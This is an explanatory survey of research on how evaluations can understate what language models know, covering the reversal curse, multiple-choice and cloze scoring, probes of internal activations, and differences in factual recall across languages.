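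Reverse training may also create a link that works only with a full description. In another experiment, Golovneva and colleagues used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. After reverse training that kept names intact, a model could give the full name from all six details in a biography 99% of the time. Given only the date of birth, it did so 0% of the time. The researchers think the model had linked the name to all the details together, so a single detail was not enough to recall it.

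A model that predicts text from left to right can also learn to reverse facts without a new training task, so this way of predicting does not make the reversal curse inevitable. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the training data and got a 1-billion-parameter model to answer 50% of reverse questions, up from almost none.

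### When a model can use a fact in reverse

Even ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts lets a model answer some reverse questions, provided that the prompt shows it the possible answers. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six small chat models on the invented celebrities and tested each fact with free answers and with four options. The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B. (The free-answer scores measure how many of the right words appeared in the reply.)

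| Question | Format | Name came first in training | Description came first in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name given, description wanted | Free answer | 94.4% | 4.9% |
| Description given, name wanted | Free answer | 2.7% | 86.1% |
| Name given, description wanted | Four options | 71.8% | 28.1% |
| Description given, name wanted | Four options | 78.3% | 31.4% |

When the name came before the description in training, the model almost never produced the name when given the description, but it picked the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. After the usual correction for guessing, that means it knew about 71% of the answers. So the invented facts were more accessible than the log-probabilities suggested, though the model may still have had no link from descriptions to names.

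For the other facts, where the description had come first in training, the model could usually produce the name unaided. But when the right name was listed among multiple-choice options, it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues think this happens because models start from the names they see and try to recall a description for each. That works if the name came first in training but fails if it came second, even when the model has learned a direct link from the description to the name.

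To test this, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Between 70% and 100% of these facts began with a name. One model, asked about an underwater symphony, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him, although its training text had named Uriah Hawthorne. This tendency to start with a name was hard to change. Training for 20 passes over the data instead of three didn't help, and training on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved scores only for those people.

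A model can use the same method without options if it comes up with the names itself. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model trained to propose possible answers and then check each one against what it remembers about it. This somewhat improved its answers about the invented celebrities, but putting the original fact in the prompt worked better. The method fails if the model never proposes the right name.

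### One two-way fact or two separate entries?

A model that learns to answer in both directions may have stored one fact that it can use either way, or it may have learned the reverse as a second fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse for evidence of which of these had happened.

The experiments used four sets of invented facts. The simplest, Simple Reversal, has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and each fact is three tokens long. Another contains sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The training data included many facts in both orders, which taught the models that the relations can be reversed, but it included each test fact in only one order. Below, the *source* is what the training sentence begins with, and the *target* is what it ends with.

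The researchers compared ordinary next-token training with two alternatives. In the first, *masked language modelling*, the model has to fill in hidden tokens using the rest of the sentence. They used BERT-Large for this, except on Simple Reversal, where they trained small models from scratch. In the second, a left-to-right model, here Gemma-3 4B, gets a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden, followed by the complete sentence, so it has to restore the missing tokens.

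Models trained the ordinary way gave almost no right answers in the reverse direction. The table shows the results of the other two methods on three of the sets, and the results when training never hid the source.

| Invented facts | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
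| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last two rows compare different models, so masked language modelling is not necessarily the better method. BERT-Large's success also conflicts with earlier work, cited by Golovneva and colleagues, in which models of this kind still showed the reversal curse.

The zeros suggest that the model learns to go from target to source only if training makes it predict the source. If the model had stored a single two-way fact, training it to predict the target should have been enough.

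Another possible explanation for the zeros is that a model cannot produce a name it has never practised producing, whatever links it has stored. In a further experiment, the researchers let a masked model see the target in every training sentence but never made it predict the target, and it scored 0% even in the original order. Simple Reversal is the best evidence against this explanation. Its sources and targets appear to come from the same 1,000 entities, so the model would have practised producing each entity as the target of other facts, yet it still failed.

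Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations just before they gave an answer. If both directions used one stored fact, the activations for a fact and its reverse should be more alike than those for two unrelated facts. They were far apart in both kinds of model, and in the masked models they were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts.

The two directions could still be connected if the same change in activations always turned a fact into its reverse. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. For the left-to-right model, the classifier did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. For the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same source.

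Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries. The evidence supports this but isn't decisive. The classifier could find only linear patterns, as they acknowledge, and the distances are averages over 20 facts. They also measured activations just before the model gave its answer, which was the source in one case and the target in the other. Those activations could differ even if an earlier part of the network used a shared fact.

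Experiments that edit facts in a model also suggest that it stores the two directions of a fact separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which an edit changed the answer in one direction but not in the other. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models store facts from pretraining partly by task format, so direction may not be the only thing that separates them.

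Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the reversal curse arises because a model represents the same person inconsistently in different roles and mixes up its representations of different concepts. They built a differently designed model that could reverse facts without special training data, which suggests that the reversal curse is a feature of current models and not of neural networks in general.

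### Writing questions in the right direction

If a model stores the two directions separately, a test of one direction doesn't show what it can do in the other. An evaluator who asked GPT-4 only to name the children of the 1,573 parents would have concluded that it knew a third of these relationships, though it had named all of these parents when asked about their children. A user could have found the rest by asking for the parents of all 1,000 celebrities and searching the answers for each parent's name, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

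That would take many questions, but it needs no access to the weights and no new training. It works whenever the user can list the possible answers, so a low score on reverse questions is a poor measure of what such a user could obtain. The score is a better measure when the list is too long to go through.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking about each fact in both directions and reporting the scores separately. If they can ask only one question, it should usually name whatever texts tend to mention first, such as the celebrity rather than the parent. Multiple choice isn't a safe substitute, because Llama-3 8B did little better than guessing on facts it could state unaided 86% of the time.

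## What do probabilities and internal states show that sampled answers do not?

Multiple-choice questions can hide knowledge, as they did with Llama-3 8B and the invented celebrities. A model's score on such questions can depend on how testers determine which option it chose. Researchers can also examine a model's token probabilities and activations for knowledge that its written answer doesn't show.

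### Three ways to score one question

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, give the example of a school question about the main material in Earth's core. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Testers can score a model on it in three ways:

- They let the model write a reply and look for its choice.
- They list the options as A to D and compare the probabilities of the four letters as the next token.
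- They show only the question, compute how likely the model is to continue with "basalt", "iron" and so on, and take the likeliest. Researchers call this cloze scoring.

A written reply can fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to answer 1,200 logic questions with just "yes" or "no". The model scored 84.8% on its written replies, 113 of which contained neither word. It scored 94.3% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

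To answer with a letter, a model also has to link the right option to its label, which many small models can't do. When Gu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option texts, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, scored 38.1% on the ARC-Challenge science questions. When they compared the probabilities of the letters, it scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the weaker models among the 15 they tested showed the same pattern. Someone who used only letters would have concluded that TinyLlama knew none of the answers.

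Models can learn to answer by letter partway through training. Early in training, the open model OLMo-7B scored at chance on MMLU when scored by letter, but already above chance when scored by option text. The letter score began to rise only after about 400 billion tokens of training text, and later overtook the option-text score. Some of that rise must have come from learning the format, since the model could already rank some of the answers correctly.

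For strong models, scoring the text of each option (cloze scoring) measures knowledge less well than having the model choose a letter. Llama-3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with option texts. With letters, the model sees all the options and can compare them. Cloze scoring rates each text separately, so a correct answer with unusual wording can score lower than a wrong one. Gu and colleagues recommend trying both formats and keeping the better score.

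A letter score can also be far too high. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested SmolLM2-135M on pairs of answers in which the correct one always came first, and the model scored 97.5%. With the order reversed, it scored 0.5%. When scored by option text instead of by letter, it got 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model almost always chose the first option, regardless of content. A better score in a second format is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only if the correct answer appears equally often in each position.

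### One answer, several wordings

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe a further problem with cloze scoring. A model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC", while the test counts only one.

Suppose a question asks where someone could relax in warm, bubbling water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model might give "hot tub" a probability of 0.60, "jacuzzi" 0.25, "whirlpool bath" 0.01 and "puddle" 0.02. The model has put 86% of its probability on names for the right answer, but cloze scoring picks "puddle" because it has a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

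*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition by subtracting the probability of each option's listed wording from the total probability of all its wordings, then adding up the differences. In the example, the whirlpool bath contributes 0.85. Competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability of everything outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two most likely options. If "whirlpool bath" had 0.7, "puddle" 0.2 and everything else 0.1, the gap would be 0.5, so competition couldn't change the choice.

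Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by asking how much the question raises the probability of each option. In the version that Gu and colleagues use, the score is

ln [P(a | q) / P(a | u)],

where a is the option, q the question and u a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". Suppose that after the neutral prompt "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.00001 and "puddle" 0.0001. The question makes the first 1,000 times likelier and the second 200 times, so the model now gets credit for the right answer. Holtzman and colleagues report consistent gains from their correction on every GPT-2 and GPT-3 model they tried. However, as the title of the 2023 paper says, getting a model to put more probability on the listed options doesn't always make it more accurate, so competition can't be the only cause of these errors.

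Length causes a similar distortion, because longer options tend to have lower probabilities. Testers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters to compensate. Gu and colleagues found that the best correction differed from test to test.

On open questions too, a model's probability for the correct answer can be split among different wordings. Suppose the correct answer is New York, and a model gives "NYC" and "New York City" a probability of 0.3 each and "Boston" 0.4. Its most likely answer is wrong, but looking at the probabilities of many possible answers would show that it gives New York a higher total probability than Boston.

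### Ranking a thousand answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can rank a right answer above wrong ones even when it doesn't produce the right one. They used the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and music labels.

For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5-14B, compared each distinct answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. For 64% of the questions, the exact reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand.

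They then scored every answer on the list and counted how often a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

Ranking answers at random would give an average K of 0.5. A K of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one because of the cost.

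The researchers compared four scoring methods:

- *Answer probability* is the probability that the model would write exactly this answer.
- *Length-normalised probability* takes the nth root of that figure, where n is the number of tokens in the answer.
- *Self-verification* shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "correct" as the score.
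- The *probe* is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer after the model has processed the question and the answer. It estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

The first three use only the model's output probabilities. If the probe has a clearly higher K than the best of them, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

### The maker of the Volvo B58

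One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B's list had two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table gives the four scores for each answer.

| Answer | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Self-verification | Probe |
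|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

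Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so K is 3/8. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces K to 2/8. Self-verification ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two. Ties don't count, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both right answers above every wrong answer, so K is 1.

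The example explains the method well, but it is weak evidence that Gemma knew who makes the bus. The word "Volvo" appears in the question and in both right answers, but in none of the wrong ones, so a method that preferred answers repeating a word from the question would also get all eight pairs right. A random ranking would have a 1 in 15 chance of putting both right answers on top. The probe also scored every answer below 0.5, so it would have classified all six as wrong if the researchers had used it to judge them one at a time.

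### How large the gap was

The probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four kinds of question, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities. This is a relative difference, so it could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

Self-verification was always the best of the other three methods. Llama's gap was small because it was comparatively good at judging proposed answers. Its gap would have been considerably larger if measured against answer probability alone. Asking these models to check an answer therefore gave access to much of what they failed to produce, with no need to look at their activations.

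Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe sometimes picked out correct answers that the models practically never gave. On average, 7.2% of the questions met three conditions: none of the 1,000 samples was right, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

Luck can't explain most of these cases if the list of wrong answers was long, because a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first. The reported figures work out to more than 200 distinct wrong answers per question about spouses. Luck is a more likely explanation when the list is short, as it was for the Volvo B58.

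Probing is weaker evidence than the other methods in this report that a model encodes a fact, because the model never reproduced these answers. The researchers supplied them, and a classifier then picked them out.

### What each kind of access adds

K measures how well a method ranks answers, but people usually want to know how often the top answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues also tested this, and the table shows the accuracy of different ways of choosing one of the sampled answers.

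| Method of choosing | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, no sampling | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
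| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy by 1.1 points over the greedy answer, and choosing with the probe instead raised it by 2.5 points. The probe's gain is about as small as the usual gain from better prompting, even though it required 1,000 samples per question and access to the model's activations.

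We can't attribute all of the probe's 1.4 points to internal states, because the comparison leaves out self-verification. Self-verification was the strongest output-based method by K and might have chosen better answers than answer probability did.

Adding the reference answer raised accuracy by a further 8.3 points, to 32.0%. This gain measures how often the model would have chosen correctly if it had generated the right answer. Like the gain from First-Token Cueing, it isn't headroom, because the tester had to know the answer. Someone with the weights could get part of this gain without knowing the answer, for example by running the probe on a list of every company that makes buses. The right answer would then have to outscore all the other companies as well as the wrong answers the model generated.

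A larger gap in K did not bring a larger gain in accuracy. Gemma had the widest gap, but the probe raised its accuracy by only one point, the smallest gain of the three models, and adding the reference answer also helped Gemma the least. Every correctly ranked pair raises K, so K can rise a lot while a wrong answer still ranks first.

The last row of the table shows that the samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, while the probe selected a right answer for far fewer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these right answers were lucky guesses, which there is no reason to expect a model to rank first.

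### Could the probe have learned something else?

During training, the probe could learn the facts itself or pick up a pattern unrelated to what the model knows. To reduce this risk, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. Otherwise, the probe could have learned about a marriage from a question about one spouse and used it on a question about the other.

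The probe's training examples were chosen so that it had to tell right answers from wrong ones and couldn't succeed just by detecting whether the model was sure of itself. The examples came from questions the model normally got right. Its greedy answer served as the right example, and the wrong example came from sampling with more randomness until the model answered the same question incorrectly, so the wrong examples were plausible mistakes.

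The researchers also checked 1,080 of the judge's marks by hand. When the judge marked an answer right, the mark was correct 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of question. Requiring an exact match with the reference would have missed most of the right answers. Grading errors still matter, especially for the 7.2%, because one wrong mark can decide whether a ranking counts as perfect.

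The inserted answers are the weakest part of the design. During training, every right example matched a reference answer word for word, while the wrong examples came from highly random sampling, so the probe could have learned to prefer answers that look like reference answers. In the test, the inserted answer was also worded exactly like a reference answer, and the other answers were again sampled from the model. The scores for the Volvo B58 fit this explanation, since the inserted "Volvo Buses" got 0.465 while the sampled "Volvo", which was also right, got 0.080. They also fit the simpler explanation that Gemma knew the bus division was the more precise answer.

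A good control would be to insert a wrong answer with the right form, such as another bus maker, taken from the reference answer to a similar question. If the probe often ranked these answers first too, the form of the answer would explain much of the result.

The small gain, from 22.3% to 23.7%, is better established than the large one. It is less open to this objection because both methods chose from the same sampled answers.

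The 40% gap is between the probe and self-verification. Both test recognition, so the gap can't be explained by recognising an answer being easier than producing it. That objection does apply to comparisons between the probe and the model's own answers. A better prompt for self-verification might still have closed the gap. The researchers' definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible method based on output probabilities, but they tested only three.

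### How much is already in the output?

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is available in a model's output probabilities. They showed models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the 1,200 cases, and in the other half a small change had made it invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered yes every time, so it scored 50%.

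The *margin* is the amount by which the model preferred "yes" to "no". In random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the higher margin 89% of the time. A probe ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time. The model could therefore tell many of the cases apart, but its preference for "yes" was so strong that the difference never affected its answer. Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised accuracy to 81.0%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 81.4%.

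In larger models, the probe was only slightly more accurate than the margin. It ranked 98.9% of pairs correctly in both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions, while the margin ranked 97.9% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

This explanation can't account for the gap in *Inside-Out*. K compares answers to the same question, so a general tendency to call answers correct would raise all their scores without changing their order. The logic experiment is still a warning that a probe can do much better than a model's written answers yet add little to its output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues used artificial logic problems rather than factual recall, so the small advantage they found for the probe may not hold for facts.

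They also found that when models had to write the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. These models often failed by writing fragments, which is less likely when the answer is a name. The same check would still be worth running on inserted answers, since it could show whether their form identifies them.

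### What else could a probe be detecting?

A probe may also succeed because some questions are easy for every model. To test this, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes trained on a model's own activations with probes trained on another model's. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own activations predicted its correctness better in all nine comparisons. They had no such advantage in mathematics. The factual result supports the view that activations contain information about what a particular model knows. However, the probes did much worse on the questions where the models differed than on the full test, so a good part of their usual success comes from questions where the models agree. K avoids this problem because it compares only answers to the same question.

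Even information specific to one model may not show whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is drawing on something it has learned. When a strong association leads a model to a false answer, its internal processing can look almost the same as when it recalls a fact, so a probe should have the most trouble with mistakes of this kind. "BMW" may be one of them, since BMW does make something called the B58.

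Researchers could settle some of these doubts by checking the training data. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of this kind consistently find a gap between what models encode and what they express, but rarely examine what the models were trained on. A high probe score for "Volvo Buses" probably reflects a stored fact if the training data names the maker of the Volvo B58 many times. If the data never mentions the bus, the probe must be relying on something else, such as the name in the question.

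## Why does the language of the question change what a model seems to know?

A model's training data may contain a fact in only one language. Many German websites mention that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but few Korean ones do. A model that learned this from German text may name him when asked in German but not in Korean. Someone who tested it only in Korean would wrongly conclude that it had never learned the fact.

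### Accuracy and overlap

Accuracy by language is the share of questions that a model gets right in each language. Suppose a test covers ten facts, and a model gets the first five right only in English and the other five right only in Korean. It scores 50% in both languages, but it can state all ten facts. If it got only the first five right in both languages, its scores would be the same, but the test would give evidence of knowledge for only five facts.

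To tell these cases apart, testers also need to know how consistent the model is across languages. One measure is the number of facts it gets right in both languages, divided by the number it gets right in at least one. This ratio is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

### Facts documented in one language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions about Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. Gemini wrote a question about each article, and people checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. This produced 384 questions, each in 12 languages. A question's *source language* is the language of its article.

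The best models of early 2025 often answered a question correctly in one language but not in another. When Gemini 2.0 Pro got a question right in the source language, it got 65.0% of the translated versions right. The figure was 67.0% for GPT-4o and 17% to 40% for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Models did better on the translated versions when the two languages shared a script. Results between Indonesian and the other Latin-script languages were about as good as results among those other languages, although Indonesian is unrelated to them.

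Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on newer models in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. The table shows their results, averaged over pairs of a question and one of its other languages. The last column is the sum of the first two minus the third.

| Model | Right in source language | Right in other language | Right in both | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
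| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 29.0% | 47% |

GPT-5 scored only 6 points lower in other languages, but it missed about a fifth of the facts it had got right in the source language. The average understates this loss because GPT-5 also got nearly 8% of the pairs right only in the other language. Difficulty carrying facts over from the source language doesn't easily explain these gains, which suggest that some of the answers would change if the model tried again. The source-language scores also have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so GPT-5 mini's gap of 3.8 points could be due to chance.

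*The Masked Advantage* (2026) finds that GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 answer most questions about a particular culture better in the local language. Weaker models may have the same advantage, hidden by their poorer command of the language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), the four frontier models tested tend to do better on regional knowledge in the local language, while most open-weight models do better in English translation.

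*Macaron* (2026) found a small advantage for English instead. Closed models that reason before answering scored 82.4% on its multiple-choice questions in English and 81.1% in local languages. Its questions test reasoning about cultures as well as recall, which may explain the difference.

### Can the model read the question?

Goldman and colleagues tested whether a model fails in a language like Korean because it reads that language badly. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia passage in the source language and asked the question in another language. The share of cases it got right in both languages rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, so it could read the questions and translate the answers but had difficulty recalling the facts without the passage.

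Smaller hints helped less. Telling the model it could use knowledge from other languages made no significant difference. Naming the source language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%.

Reading can still be a problem for small models. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models Wikipedia documents containing facts too recent for them to have learned. When only one document contained the answer, the language of the question made little or no significant difference to the closed models' scores. Three open models with 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 18 points higher when the question was in that document's language. A gap between languages in such a model's factual scores is therefore weaker evidence of a recall failure.

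### Losing the answer in the last layers

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage at which a model goes wrong. They tested two small, older open models, LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, on 2,619 facts. At each layer, they converted the model's activations into a ranking of possible next tokens.

When LLaMA2 answered correctly, the right answer began rising in this ranking at about layer 12, both in English and in the question's language. From layer 28, the English version fell while the version in the question's language kept rising. BLOOM showed the same pattern, starting at layers 15 and 19. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models find the answer in a form that is largely independent of language, then convert it into the output language in the last few layers.

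Their comparison of activations supports this. Activations for the same question in two languages were very similar in the middle layers and diverged near the end. Activations for two different questions of the same type, such as Canada's capital in one language and Spain's in another, began to diverge much earlier, so the type of question does not fully explain the similarity.

Wrong answers followed the same path until the last layers. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. On average, the right answer rose in the ranking even when the model got the question wrong, and the wrong answer overtook it only in the late layers. But a right answer can rise thousands of places without coming close to first, so the average doesn't show how many of these facts the models had found.

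The researchers then tried to bypass the faulty layers. They approximated them with a linear function,

h_N ≈ W × h_n + b,

where h_n is the activation at a late layer n and h_N is the activation at the last layer. They estimated W and b separately for each language, using 25 facts of each type that the model already got right.

This shortcut raised LLaMA2's average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% and BLOOM's from 43.2% to 51.7%. The facts the models newly got right were not used to build it, which is good evidence that the models had stored most of them. However, the shortcut could also have favoured answers that are common in the test. The gain is equivalent to correcting only about one in every six or seven errors. The models may not have known many of the other facts, or a linear function may be too simple to recover them.

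Another experiment suggests that part of the gap comes from how the question is worded. Piratla and colleagues translated questions but left the names of people, places and organisations in the source language. This closed 60–70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. The original names may have helped the models recognise whom or what the question was about. They also reveal the source language, which was a useful hint in Goldman and colleagues' test.

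### Are the answers just more random?

Piratla and colleagues argue that models usually favour the same answer in every language but are less sure of it in some. They describe a model's answers in the source language as random draws with probabilities

softmax(α × z),

where z gives each possible answer a score and α controls how strongly the model prefers high-scoring answers. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. On their account, asking in another language usually lowers α but leaves z unchanged. The alternative is that z changes, so that a different answer comes first. They call the resulting errors unbiased if only α changes and biased if the top answer changes.

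One of their example questions is when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was established. The right answer is 1992. Suppose a model chooses among 50 years, and in Hindi it gives 1992 a probability of 95% and splits the other 5% equally among the wrong years. If α is half as large in Hebrew, the probability of 1992 falls to 38%, but each wrong year still has only about 1%.

Sampling repeatedly and taking the most frequent answer should therefore recover the right one. In this example, the most frequent of ten Hebrew answers would be 1992 about 90% of the time. If the model instead gave one wrong year a probability of 38% and all the others about 1%, the same vote would usually pick that wrong year. So voting should make the two languages agree if the errors are random, but preserve the disagreement if the model favours a different answer in each language.

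Xing, He and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 gave Lionel Messi's then-current club, Paris Saint-Germain, when asked in English and Spanish, but his former club, Barcelona, when asked in Chinese and Japanese. The model may have learned the older fact more strongly in those languages, in which case asking again would not help.

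### What repeated sampling found

Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers per question and language from the five models in the table. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning, averaged these for each language, and measured the distance between the source language's average and the others. The distance fell steadily as they averaged more answers. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the final distance was within the range they would expect for equivalent answers.

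That doesn't mean randomness causes 90% of the gap. The 90% covers all questions, including those that the models got right or wrong in every language. The gaps in the table are between 4 and 13 points, so biased answers to a tenth of the questions could in principle account for most of them. The researchers also averaged the answers from all 11 other languages, which could hide a consistent error in one language.

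The questions that ask for a year are a better test because a simple program can grade them in any language. For three of four models, voting on these questions raised accuracy in the other languages enough that the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. This supports the randomness account, but only about 18% of the questions ask for a year, so a moderate gap could remain without reaching significance.

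*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studies models that use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. It also reports that answers vary more from run to run in languages with less training data. But it estimates the overall variation at only 1–2%, far too little to explain the differences between languages. GLM-4.5-Air, for example, got 202 of 383 ECLeKTic questions right in some languages and wrong in others.

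They sampled with very little randomness, so the model nearly always gave its most likely answer. If changing the language only lowered α, that answer should have been the same in every language, and there should have been few mixed results. Piratla and colleagues warn that removing randomness can shift the answers. For Kreeda Bharti, Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave 1986 at the lowest randomness setting, while its answers at the normal setting averaged 1991.7. Their objection is reasonable for a model that reasons before answering, because the most likely reasoning may not lead to the most likely answer. It applies less well to models that answer directly in a few words, as these were instructed to do.

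A mixture of the two accounts fits the evidence better than either alone. When a model barely recalls a fact, several answers have similar probabilities, and a small error in processing a name or converting the answer can change which is most probable. Rewording a question in English can also change the most probable answer. When GLM-4.5-Air was asked 250 questions in 11 English wordings each, it got 76 of them right in some wordings and wrong in others.

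### Reasoning in another language

If a model recalls a fact better in another language, letting it reason in that language may help. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models received all their instructions in the language of the question.

The table shows the gain in accuracy over a direct answer. CLIKE is a test of facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested.

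| Language of the reasoning | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 6 points | 7 points |
| English | 9 points | 12 points |
| Chosen by the model after considering the fact's origin | 15 points | 16 points |

These gains count as headroom, unlike those from First-Token Cueing. Letting the model choose the language worked slightly better than telling it to use the source language (53.1% compared with 51.0%). So considering where a fact comes from may itself help the model recall it, much as related facts helped Gemini recall the kings of Nepal.

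The results don't settle the dispute between the two accounts. Reasoning in a stronger language could let the model recall a fact it can't recall in the language of the question, or it could just increase the model's confidence in an answer it already favoured.

### Refusals and unlearning

A model may also refuse a question in one language and answer it in another. This can happen if a developer uses mostly English examples to train the model to refuse. If a model gets 80% of the questions it attempts right, it will score 48% in a language where it refuses 40% of questions and 72% in one where it refuses 10%. An evaluator who doesn't record refusals separately for each language could mistake the 24-point difference for a gap in knowledge.

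A refusal mechanism shared across languages could produce such differences by responding more strongly to a request in one language than in another. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that languages share the direction that controls refusal. Refusals probably explain little of the ECLeKTic results, because the benchmark's questions give a model few reasons to refuse, but refusals could matter a great deal on a test of hazardous biology.

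Unlearning could have effects that are just as uneven across languages. If it changes how a model processes English text about a topic, the model might still recall the same facts when asked in another language.

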